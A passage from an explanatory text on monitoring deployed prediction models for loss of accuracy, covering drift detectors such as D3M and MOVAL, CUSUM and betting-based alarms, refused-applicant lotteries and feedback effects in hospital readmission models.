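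The study was retrospective, so nobody had to decide what to do about an alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions only a few recent reports on monitoring in operational use. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies suggest a sensible role for these monitors. A hospital can record what its images look like when it accepts a tool, then re-evaluate the tool's performance if the images change.

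### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

An input can change without affecting the decisions much if the model gives it little weight or works equally well for the new cases. The half-point rise in male customers is probably such a change.

Suppose a scorecard treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, so every potential customer gains an enquiry. The customers are no riskier than before, but the scorecard now rates some of them as high risk, and a bank that followed it would turn away good borrowers. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* presents this as a disturbance with no real effect on the model's accuracy, which seems to understate the effect.

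The opposite case, where decisions get worse but the inputs don't change, is more worrying. Besides the closed employer, the review mentions scorecards that predict which customers in arrears will repay. Rising prices and interest rates can reduce customers' ability to pay before any recorded input changes. Comparing inputs also cannot detect a cause outside the scorecard, such as the sales agent who makes the call.

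An alarm doesn't identify its cause either, as with the drop in page visits on the shopping website. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or because a fault has replaced their activity with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

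### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods also estimate how much accuracy a model has lost. The simplest reweights old cases with known outcomes to match the current mix of cases. Suppose a model was right for 70% of inactive subscribers and 90% of active ones, and the inactive share has risen from 20% to 40%. Its estimated accuracy falls from 86% to 82%. This calculation assumes inactive subscribers behave as they did before. Another method, optimal transport, pairs each new case with an old one and uses the old case's outcome. It makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the people have stayed the same and only their recorded values have changed.

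Leest and colleagues tested both on the streaming data by simulating a change in behaviour, a fault that zeroed half the activity records, and a mixture of the two. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of leavers that the model flags. The table gives the average size of the error in each estimate.

| What changed | Assume no loss | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
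|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but when the assumption failed, the estimate was worse than assuming the model's performance had not changed. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on old data. This generally improved the estimates, but only for faults that the operator has the instruments to observe.

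#### D3M: disagreement among plausible models

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) is designed to raise an alarm when accuracy has probably fallen and to ignore harmless changes. The method, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on familiar cases, because the training data constrains their predictions. They may disagree on unfamiliar cases, and when they do, the model in use is more likely to be wrong.

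The method has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The average of their predictions becomes the model in use.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor takes a batch of old cases that played no part in training, draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, and counts how often each set differs from the model in use. It keeps the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives the normal range.
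3. **Deploy.** The monitor does the same for a batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is in, say, the top 10% of that range.

A bank might use D3M to monitor its loan model on batches of 20 applications. In old batches, the set of predictions that differs most from the model's usually differs on four or five applications, and on seven or more in only one batch in ten. If it differs on nine in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm. The bank doesn't need outcomes for this check and no longer needs the training data, which helps when that data is confidential.

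The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome has stayed the same, so it offers no protection against the closed employer. It also assumes that the mix of cases has shifted by no more than a limit, κ. This is a total variation distance, roughly the share of cases that would have to change to turn the old mix into the new one, which is 10% in the score-band example. Greater disagreement is guaranteed to mean lower accuracy only if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error rate. With κ at 10% and ε at 5%, that is a rise of 30 percentage points. D3M may well be right about smaller rises, but the proof doesn't cover them.

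The proofs also apply to an idealised version that searches every model that fits the old data well, whereas D3M only samples from them. Even the idealised version can fail if the plausible models disagree as much on familiar cases as on new ones, and collecting more cases doesn't help. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public data sets where accuracy was known to fall. For heart disease, they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. For everyday photographs, they trained on one collection and tested on another that other researchers had gathered to resemble it. For cancer in tissue slides, the test images came from a different hospital than the training images. The table gives the share of batches that led to an alarm.

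| Method and batch size | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 cases | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M, 50 cases | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M, 200 cases | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Detectron, 50 cases | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Old-versus-new classifier, 50 cases | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Black box shift detection, 50 cases | 46% | 12% | 87% |

Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement, did better than D3M on two of the three data sets with 50 cases, but it needs the training data and has to adjust a model for each check. The old-versus-new classifier did best on heart disease but almost never detected the change in the photographs, so a good result on one data set is a poor guide to how a method will do on another.

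D3M's results varied a lot between runs. On the heart disease data with 50 cases, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. The researchers also repeated the runs until they had ten with a false alarm rate below 10% on old data, and counted only those. An operator could apply the same filter before using D3M, since the filter requires only old cases, but a first attempt to set it up might do worse than the results in the table.

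They also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. These results suggest that D3M can distinguish harmful from harmless changes, although the researchers created the age shift themselves.

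D3M requires a neural network, or something trained in a similar way, with the special last layer, so a bank can't simply attach it to an ordinary points-based scorecard. An operator that buys its model would need the developer's help to use D3M.

#### MOVAL: estimates from the model's confidence

MOVAL estimates how much a model's performance has dropped instead of raising an alarm. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues developed it mainly for medical images (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026). It starts with the probability a model assigns to each answer. If a model is 90% sure of one answer and 70% sure of another, it should be right 80% of the time on average.

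Neural networks are often too confident, so MOVAL first adjusts their predicted probabilities on old cases with known answers until the estimated accuracy matches the real accuracy. It makes a separate adjustment for each answer and combines several measures of confidence, so it can also estimate, for example, the share of diseased patients the model detects. Earlier methods applied one adjustment to all answers, which works badly when one answer is rare because models tend to be overconfident about the common answer and underconfident about the rare one.

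Li and colleagues tested the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks. They report that, compared with the best existing methods, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks and by more than half in tasks that involve marking out regions of an image. They focus on changes in how images are made, such as a different scanner, so the results may not apply to loans or benefit claims.

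D3M gives a yes or no answer, and its users can choose how often it raises a false alarm when the data haven't changed. MOVAL estimates how many cases the model is getting wrong, which is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to keep using the model. It also works with an existing model's outputs and doesn't require a special last layer. But it shares D3M's main weakness. If applicants look the same but default more often, the model's confidence doesn't change, so MOVAL's estimate doesn't either.

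#### Adding a few known outcomes

Monitors that use no outcomes can guarantee a false alarm rate only by assuming that the model's probabilities are trustworthy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead proposes using predictions to fill in the missing outcomes, then correcting the result with a small sample of real ones. Suppose the filled-in outcomes give an error rate of 8% across 10,000 cases. In a sample of 200 cases with real outcomes, the same procedure gives 7%, but the true rate is 12%. Adding the 5-point difference to 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13% for all the cases.

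A hospital can quickly get a labeled sample of recent cases by asking a radiologist to read 200 images, but a lender's only complete outcomes come from loans made a year ago, before any change it is now worried about.

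## How quickly can a monitor raise an alarm, and how often will it be wrong?

An operator that checks a new sample of cases every week still has to decide how bad a week must be before it raises an alarm. Suppose a benefits agency has staff recheck 200 randomly chosen decisions a week. When the system works normally, they find errors in 5% of them, or 10 a week on average, but chance alone might produce 7 errors one week and 13 the next. Reacting to every bad week would waste a lot of staff time, but wrong decisions would accumulate if the agency waited for overwhelming proof.

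### Why repeated tests go wrong

Analysts often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a single test. If the agency runs such a test every week on fresh data, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52).

Repeated tests on overlapping data can also raise many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines software that uses a language model to grade another system's answers. A common way to check such a grader is to compare its recent grades with human ones, repeating a test at the 5% significance level whenever a new grade arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

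One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each of 52 weekly tests then gets about 0.1%, so the agency would raise an alarm only after a week with at least 22 errors. If the error rate rose to 7%, however, the agency would wait an average of 41 weeks for such a week.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a statistic over time against a control limit, and the operator raises an alarm when the statistic crosses the limit. In the simplest version, the agency plots its weekly error count and raises an alarm when the count reaches 20.

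That chart ignores a run of moderately bad weeks. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, and k is an allowance that the agency subtracts each week. The sum never falls below zero, and the agency raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit, h. If the agency wants to detect a rise from 10 errors a week to 14, it can set k halfway between them at 12, and h at 10. A bad spell might look like this:

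| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 13 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 6, although no single week came close to 20 errors.

The next table compares the two charts, assuming that errors occur independently and that the sum is at zero when the error rate rises.

| | Average time to a false alarm (errors stay at 5%) | Average time to an alarm (errors rise to 7%) |
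|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 20 errors in one week | 375 weeks | 14 weeks |
| CUSUM with k = 12, h = 10 | 290 weeks | 6 weeks |

The CUSUM has somewhat more false alarms but takes less than half as long to detect the problem. Raising h to 11 would lengthen the time between false alarms to more than 400 weeks and add about half a week of delay. If the agency makes 2,000 decisions a week in total, a rise in the error rate to 7% means 40 extra wrong decisions a week, so detecting it eight weeks earlier spares about 320 people a wrong decision. The CUSUM loses this advantage when the change is large and sudden. If the error rate jumped to 15%, either chart would very probably raise an alarm in the first week.

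Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm the average run length. It can give a false sense of security, because a false alarm can come much earlier than the average. With an average of 290 weeks, there is still about a 16% chance of a false alarm in the first year.

According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. For the agency, making false alarms ten times rarer would add about three weeks to the delay. The size of the change affects the delay more. A rise from 5% to 6% produces only about a quarter as much evidence per week as a rise to 7%, so even a chart tuned to the smaller rise would take roughly four times as long to detect it.

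### Guarantees that hold however often anyone looks

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. Other methods limit the chance of ever raising one, and they are easiest to understand through betting.

The agency can start with an imaginary 1 euro and bet that the error rate has risen to 7%. For each rechecked decision, it multiplies its money by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 if the decision was wrong, and by 0.93/0.95 = 0.979 if it was right. If the true rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 = 1. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 euros to at most 1 in 20. So if the agency raises an alarm at 20 euros, the chance that it ever raises a false one is at most 5%, even if it checks after every decision for thirty years.

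A week with 14 errors multiplies the agency's money by 2.12, so four such weeks in a row at the start are enough for an alarm. But a normal week with 10 errors halves the money. After a normal year the agency has almost nothing left, and if the error rate then rises to 7%, it needs about 51 weeks to reach the 20 euros required for an alarm.

One solution is to start a new bet every week. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) divides a single euro among all possible starting weeks, with less for later ones. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches 20 euros, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%, but a bet that starts in week 53 gets only 1/2,862 of a euro. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a method that can put a full euro on each new bet. Raising the alarm at 290 euros then guarantees an average of at least 290 weeks before a false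 alarm, but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one.

The table shows the downside of each choice for the agency if the error rate rises after a normal year. The delays for the bets are based on exactly 10 errors in every normal week and 14 in every bad one.

| Method | False alarms while errors stay at 5% | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | One in 290 weeks on average | 6 weeks |
| A full new bet every week | At most one in 290 weeks on average | 7 weeks |
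| One euro divided among all starting times | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 14 weeks |
| One bet from the start | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 51 weeks |

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling the false alarm rate instead of the average run length often lengthens the delay in detection. The longer delay is probably worth accepting if a false alarm would lead a bank to withdraw a good model. If a false alarm would only take up an analyst's afternoon, the agency would do better with a CUSUM.

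A monitor can also use betting to calculate a confidence sequence, a range that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true error rate in every week at once. The range includes every rate that the bets have not yet ruled out. Ordinary confidence intervals do not guarantee this across all weeks. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) reports simulations in which intervals calculated afresh each month contained the true value in the last of 36 months in 96% of runs, but in all 36 months in only 15%. A confidence sequence contained it in all 36 months in nearly 99% of runs.

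### How detectors compare on simulated data

Farran compared his monitor, PITMonitor, with seven detectors from a popular software library. It tracks where each actual result falls within the range that the model predicted, so it can notice if a model has become overconfident. Each of 10,000 simulated streams had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. These are the results for five of the detectors:

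| Detector | Streams with a false alarm before the change | Delay after a sudden change | Delay after a gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 27 cases |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 cases | 168 cases |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 cases | 666 cases |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 case | 6 cases |

Page-Hinkley appears to be the fastest, but each detector's delay is measured only on streams where it had not already raised a false alarm, and Page-Hinkley had raised one on nearly every stream. Three detectors not in the table also had false alarm rates above 90%.

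ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure here, but its false alarm rate may increase on longer streams, whereas PITMonitor's guarantee on false alarms has no time limit. PITMonitor was also slow to detect a change that affected only some cases at first and then spread, with an average delay of 1,919 cases.

Farran used the library's default settings, so an operator who adjusted them might get very different results. In Li's experiments, a carefully calibrated Page-Hinkley detector kept false alarms within its limit but detected one real change only 8% of the time.

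### A test on mortgages

Xu's method is for models that predict which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the model predicts too few early repayments. A bank can correct that by raising all the predicted probabilities. It would be more serious if the scores no longer distinguished well between borrowers who repay early and those who don't.

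To separate the two, Xu takes the number of early repayments as given. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers repay early in a month, the monitor checks only whether those 300 are the ones with high scores. In a standard logistic model, fixing the total in this way removes the general level of repayments from the calculation. The monitor then tests, by betting, whether the slope, which measures how strongly repayments follow the scores, has fallen too far. A slope of 1 means that differences in the scores match differences in the real odds, while a slope of 0.5 means that the scores exaggerate them. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A separate monitor tracks the general level.

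Xu replayed data on 1.3 million mortgages from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, and reserved January 2016 to August 2025 for a final test. The test compared a model retrained every year with one left unchanged after 2015. The level monitor raised an alarm for both in January 2018, but the slope monitor never did. A second slope monitor, which checks for any change rather than a fall below a fixed limit, raised an alarm for the older model in April 2018. It guarantees an average run length of only 20 months, but when Xu simulated a constant slope for the same mortgages, it raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of simulations.

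In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, a restarted version of the first slope monitor detected the fall in 99% of runs, but with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM of the scores had a median delay of 16 months, though it raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had changed. The slope monitor missed the target Xu had set in advance, which was a delay no more than half that of the best rival.

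Common industry rules, which chart the population stability index and AUROC against their usual thresholds, raised an alarm in almost every run where the slope had not changed. Xu's method, with a delay of nearly four years, is too slow to be the only monitor. A bank might use a CUSUM for a quick warning and Xu's method to help decide whether to adjust the level or rebuild the model.

### When the assumptions fail

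All these calculations depend on assumptions about what normal data looks like. Suppose the agency's error rate alternates between 3% and 7% from week to week, perhaps because two teams with different habits take turns. The average is still 5%, but the chart with a limit of 20 would raise an alarm about every 29 weeks instead of every 375. Loan defaults also tend to cluster, because a recession affects many borrowers at once.

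Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a betting monitor on five sets of real forecasting data, including weather and traffic. In theory, the monitor should have raised a false alarm in at most about 7 of 135 runs, but it raised an alarm in all 135. On artificial data that met the theory's assumptions, the same software raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

The real data may have contained genuine changes, so some of the alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the full system on artificial data with no drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system kept adjusting itself, which was enough to break the monitor's assumptions. Han and Qu recommend testing the whole monitor on data without changes and reporting how often it raises an alarm. An operator can approximate this test by replaying a period it believes was stable, although it can't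 be certain that nothing changed.

### Many charts at once

Suppose the agency has 20 offices and gives each its own CUSUM, again with 200 rechecked decisions a week. If each chart has a false alarm every 290 weeks on average, the agency will have a false alarm at one of its offices about every 14 weeks.

A single chart for all the offices would avoid this but could miss a problem confined to one of them. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately did. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, Li multiplies the alarm threshold by the number of charts. For a single bet on each of the agency's 20 offices, the threshold would rise from 20 to 400 euros, which adds about four weeks of delay if errors rise to 7%. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about groups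 of patients in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Separate checks can detect a decline sooner if it affects one of the groups chosen in advance, but they require a correction for the number of groups as well as for repeated looks.

An operator that can tolerate a few false alarms may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines as the expected proportion of detections that are false. This suits an agency that can send an inspector to a single office without disturbing the others. But *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that the threshold in such a method can rise over time, so a late change may take very long to detect.

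Too many false alarms can make staff stop taking alarms seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. The agency's 20 charts would produce between three and four false alarms a year. If a real problem occurs once every two years, there will be about seven false alarms for each real one, and an inspector who has found nothing seven times will probably look less carefully the eighth time. Little evidence seems to have been published on how often this happens with decision algorithms. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues cites an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance even on monitoring AI in healthcare. A reasonable approach is to decide how many alarms the staff can properly investigate in a year and set the thresholds accordingly.

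### What to do after an alarm

When the agency's CUSUM raises an alarm, its staff should check the data first, because that is usually quick. Records may be missing, or a supplier may have changed a format. The measurement may also have changed. If the people who recheck decisions have become stricter, they will record more errors even though the system is working as before.

To detect changes in the checkers, Li suggests that the operator keep a fixed set of old cases with agreed answers and regularly mix some of them in with new ones. If the verdicts on the old cases change, the checkers have changed. In Li's experiments the checker was a language model, and the method correctly identified it as the source of the change in all 60 runs after the provider's model was replaced with another version. The operator has to include old cases often enough, or the main alarm may come before there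 is enough evidence to tell whether the checkers caused it.

If the data and the checkers are fine, the next task is to find the cause. The last week in which the CUSUM was zero is a natural estimate of when the problem began. Staff can compare errors from before and after that week to see whether the new ones come from one office, one kind of claim or one software version. Farran's method also estimates when a change began. On average, it was off by about one case for sudden changes and seven for gradual ones, but by more than 1,800 for changes that spread in stages.

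The right response depends on the cause, as with the drop in page visits on the shopping website. The agency may need to repair a data feed or retrain the model, or it can roll back a new software version that is causing the problem. If the errors are serious and nobody can find the cause, the agency should suspend the system and have staff decide the cases, which it can only do quickly if it has planned for the extra work. It should also reopen the decisions made since the problem began, because fixing the system doesn't reverse its earlier wrongful refusals.

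Automating the response to an alarm is risky. In Han and Qu's study, each alarm made the forecasting system adapt faster and partly reset what it had learned. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, alarms repeatedly triggered this response, and one model's error at the worst moment was 12 times as large as without the monitor. For two other models, the error grew so large that all six runs had to stop. Later tests showed that the reset was the cause. A bank that automatically retrained its scorecard after every alarm could do similar damage. If the alarm came from a fault that recorded incomes as zero, the bank would train the new scorecard on those false incomes.

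## What do outcomes show, and when do they mislead?

Comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal the effect of the employer's closure, which monitoring inputs and scores can't detect. But outcomes arrive late, and a bank's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees and sometimes affect the outcomes themselves.

### Accuracy, calibration and the cost of errors

The most accurate policy isn't always the best one. In the first section's example, lending to everybody would have led to fewer mistakes than following the model. But suppose a default costs the lender 6,000 euros and a repaid loan earns it 1,000. Refusing the 15 flagged applicants avoids losses of 36,000 euros on the six who would default and gives up 9,000 euros on the nine who would repay, so the lender is 27,000 euros better off with the model. This calculation leaves out the harm to the nine applicants who were refused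 loans they would have repaid.

Outcomes also show whether a model's probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the borrowers with a predicted default risk of 20% really default. To check this, the bank groups its loans by predicted risk and counts the defaults in each group. Here are the results for an invented lender that made 1,000 loans and refused nobody:

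| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 18 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 21 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The model is overconfident. Its low predictions are too low and its high ones too high. A lender that compared only totals wouldn't notice, because the totals match. The AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it measures only how well the model ranks borrowers, and the groups are in the right order.

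This matters when the lender sets a threshold. With the costs above, a loan breaks even if the risk of default is one in seven, or about 14%, so the lender would refuse everyone in the 20% group. But only 11% of them actually defaulted, and at that rate a loan earns 230 euros on average. By refusing them, the lender would give up 23,000 euros and turn away 89 people who would have repaid.

Calibration checks need a fair number of cases in each group. If the lender had made only ten loans at a predicted risk of 20%, there would be an 11% chance of no defaults even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

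### Waiting for borrowers to default

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 car loans a month, and its scorecard starts to go wrong in January. If the bank waits twelve months to see how many of January's borrowers default, it will have made 12,000 loans with the faulty scorecard by then.

A bank can get an earlier indication of defaults from a proxy, such as the number of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. In an invented example, 40 of every 1,000 borrowers normally miss an early payment, and 20 of them go on to default. Another 30 default without missing an early payment, for a total of 50. If 60 of January's 1,000 borrowers miss an early payment and the usual pattern holds, the bank can estimate by May that about 59 will default, instead of waiting until the following January to find out.

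The usual pattern may not hold, however. If the bank has started to phone people after their first missed payment, perhaps only 15 of the 60 will default, and total defaults will be lower than usual. A fault in the direct debit system could also make reliable borrowers miss a payment. The proxy covers only trouble that begins early. In the example, 30 of the 50 defaulters paid on time for the first three months, so if more people lost their jobs in the eighth month, the early figures wouldn't change.

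A proxy becomes less useful if the bank judges staff by it. Loan officers could improve the figure by letting borrowers skip the first three payments, but this would not make the borrowers better able to pay the rest.

The age of the loans can also mislead. Suppose a lender made 1,000 loans a year ago and 3,000 last month, and 5% of the older loans and 0.5% of the newer ones have defaulted. The overall default rate is only 1.6%, and it will look low for as long as the lender keeps growing quickly. Comparing each month's loans with earlier loans at the same age avoids this mistake. As each group of loans reaches twelve months, the lender should also check whether early missed payments still predict default as they used to.

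### The applicants the bank refused

Waiting won't reveal whether applicants who never received a loan would have repaid it. This is the selective labels problem, which came up earlier with overrides. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. Doctors base the decision to order a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, partly on an earlier test result, so they may never learn whether patients who tested negative had the disease.

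Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. Of the 700 borrowers, 35 default and 665 repay. The bank can calculate a default rate of 5% for the people it approved, but it can't tell how many of its refusals were mistakes. Its false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 300 would have defaulted, to 31%, if all 300 would have repaid.

The most direct solution is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. The bank picks 30 of the 300 by lottery, lends to them, and 9 default. The default rate is 30%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%. Each of the 30 stands for ten refused applicants, so the best estimate is that 90 of the 300 would have defaulted and 210 would have repaid. The false positive rate is then 210 of 875, or 24%, and the interval for the default rate gives a range of roughly 19% to 28%. The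 refusals probably make financial sense on average, but the lower end of the default rate's interval is barely above the break-even rate of 14%.

The refused applicants who are given loans anyway have to be chosen at random. If loan officers make the choice, they will pick people who look reliable to them, and a low default rate in that group is weak evidence about the other refused applicants.

With the costs used above, the 9 defaults lose 54,000 euros and the 21 repaid loans earn 21,000, so the experiment costs 33,000 euros. Approving 100 people at random would narrow the interval to about 21–40%, but it would cost 110,000 euros at the same default rate.

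The bank can spend less by approving a larger share of the applicants close to the threshold, where its losses are smaller and a change of policy is most likely. Suppose it has refused 300 applicants, of whom 100 are near misses and 200 are much riskier. It approves 20 of the near misses, of whom 3 default, and 10 of the riskier applicants, of whom 5 default. Each approved near miss then represents five people and each approved riskier applicant represents twenty, so the estimated default rate among all 300 is (3 × 5 + 5 × 20) / 300, or 38%. Without the weights it would be 27%, which is too low because the sample contains too many near misses. But with the weights, each default among the riskier applicants moves the estimate by almost seven percentage points.

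Random approvals also raise an ethical problem, because a default harms the borrower too. She may lose the car and have trouble getting credit for years. Keeping the loans small reduces the harm. The bank can also exclude anyone who plainly couldn't afford the payments, although it then learns nothing about the people it excludes. The other 270 refused applicants are no worse off than without the lottery. A small lottery for modest loans seems defensible if the bank bears most of the losses.

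Randomly withholding a decision is harder to defend when the decision protects somebody. A child welfare agency could learn a lot by randomly ignoring some high-risk reports, but few people would accept that. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem when they withhold a model's output for randomly selected patients to see how accurate the model is. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, compare this to a permanent randomised trial. They point out that once clinicians rely on a tool, patients without its output may be at greater risk or receive less than their fair share of care.

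### Predictions that change the outcome

Even complete outcome data can mislead if people act on the predictions, an effect introduced earlier as performativity. Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's discharged patients as likely to be readmitted. Without extra care, 40 of them would be readmitted. The hospital arranges follow-up appointments, which prevent 20 of these readmissions. The model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, falls from 40% to 20%. The model is as good as before, and the hospital has used it well, but the drop in PPV would make it look as if something is wrong.

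Ansari and colleagues simulated this effect with a published model. They assumed that clinicians treated more of the patients it flagged and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured performance dropped as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its real performance hadn't changed. A hospital that mistook such a drop for a real decline might retrain or abandon a useful model.

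Acting on predictions can also make a model look better than it is. A hospital may be more likely to readmit someone who arrives at the emergency department if the model has already labelled that person high-risk. The readmission then appears to confirm the prediction, even though the prediction helped cause it.

If the hospital knows how much its interventions help, it can correct the figures. Ansari and colleagues derive this formula:

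corrected PPV = observed PPV − (model's effect on the readmission rate / share of patients flagged)

In the example, follow-up prevented 20 readmissions among 1,000 patients, so the effect is −2%. Dividing that by the 10% of patients flagged gives −20%, and subtracting this from the PPV of 20% gives a corrected PPV of 40%. The effect is hard to estimate because the hospital needs to know how well follow-up works and how many more patients receive it because of the model. If the hospital gives follow-up to sicker patients and its records don't show how sick they were, it may underestimate the benefit. The formula also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. The formula recovered the true values in simulations, but the paper, a preprint, does not test it in a working hospital.

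### Comparing monitors for hospital readmissions

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to monitor a model whose predictions affect care. It is the published version of their paper on feedback loops. The algorithm in their example predicts each patient's risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days, both with and without a 5-day follow-up appointment. The clinician sees both predictions and decides whether to schedule the appointment.

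The hospital would like to know how accurate both predictions are for all its patients, but it sees only one outcome for each patient. Nobody knows whether a patient who had a follow-up appointment would have been readmitted without it.

Feng and colleagues consider three criteria that the hospital could monitor, each stricter than the last:

1. The average PPV stays above a fixed limit, and so does the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients predicted to stay out of hospital who do. This has to be true both with and without follow-up.
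2. The PPV and NPV stay above their limits within each of several groups of patients that the hospital has chosen in advance.
3. The predicted risks are not overconfident for any kind of patient. If the hospital tolerates a difference of 2 percentage points, patients with a predicted risk of 80% must have a true risk of at least 78%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% must have a true risk of at most 22%.

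The hospital can check each criterion with observed data, where clinicians decide freely, or with randomised data, where a computer assigns follow-up with known probabilities. The six resulting procedures are all variants of the CUSUM chart described in the previous section. A seventh, naive procedure calculates the PPV and NPV from the patients who received each option.

The procedures for the first two criteria use the same kind of weighting as the loan lottery. If a patient had a 25% chance of receiving the option she got, her outcome counts four times. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either option, an assumption called positivity. If clinicians always schedule follow-up for the sickest patients, weighting cannot estimate what would have happened to them without follow-up. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate because clinicians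 have more reason to follow it.

Using observed data also requires conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same recorded facts and predictions, nothing else that affects readmission influences who gets follow-up. If nurses arrange more appointments for patients who live alone, and nobody records who lives alone, this assumption may fail. The hospital cannot test the assumption with the data it has.

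| Procedure | Data | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Naive PPV and NPV | Observed | Follow-up has nothing to do with patients' risk |
| Average PPV and NPV | Randomised | Positivity, which the hospital can ensure when it sets the probabilities |
| Average PPV and NPV | Observed | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| PPV and NPV by group | Randomised | Positivity, as above |
| PPV and NPV by group | Observed | Positivity and conditional exchangeability, though the hospital can leave out groups where positivity fails |
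| No overconfidence | Randomised | Nothing beyond the randomisation itself |
| No overconfidence | Observed | Conditional exchangeability |

The third criterion compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the option she actually received, so it uses no weights and doesn't need positivity. The hospital can also start monitoring sooner. To calculate weights from observed data, it would first have to spend time learning how its clinicians decide who gets follow-up.

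#### The simulation

Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on a simulated sequence of patients in which the link between patients' characteristics and their risk of readmission changed suddenly at patient 500. They set the control limits so that each adjusted procedure would have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

The simulations covered twelve kinds of change. Each shifted either the outcome risk with follow-up or the risk without it by 10 or 20 percentage points. The change applied to all patients, to a group that the monitor was tracking, or to a group that only partly overlapped with the tracked one.

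Clinicians in the simulation followed the algorithm closely. If it predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 30 percentage points, the patient had about an 86% chance of getting an appointment. In the randomised data, the chance was about 65%, so the randomisation still favoured the recommended option.

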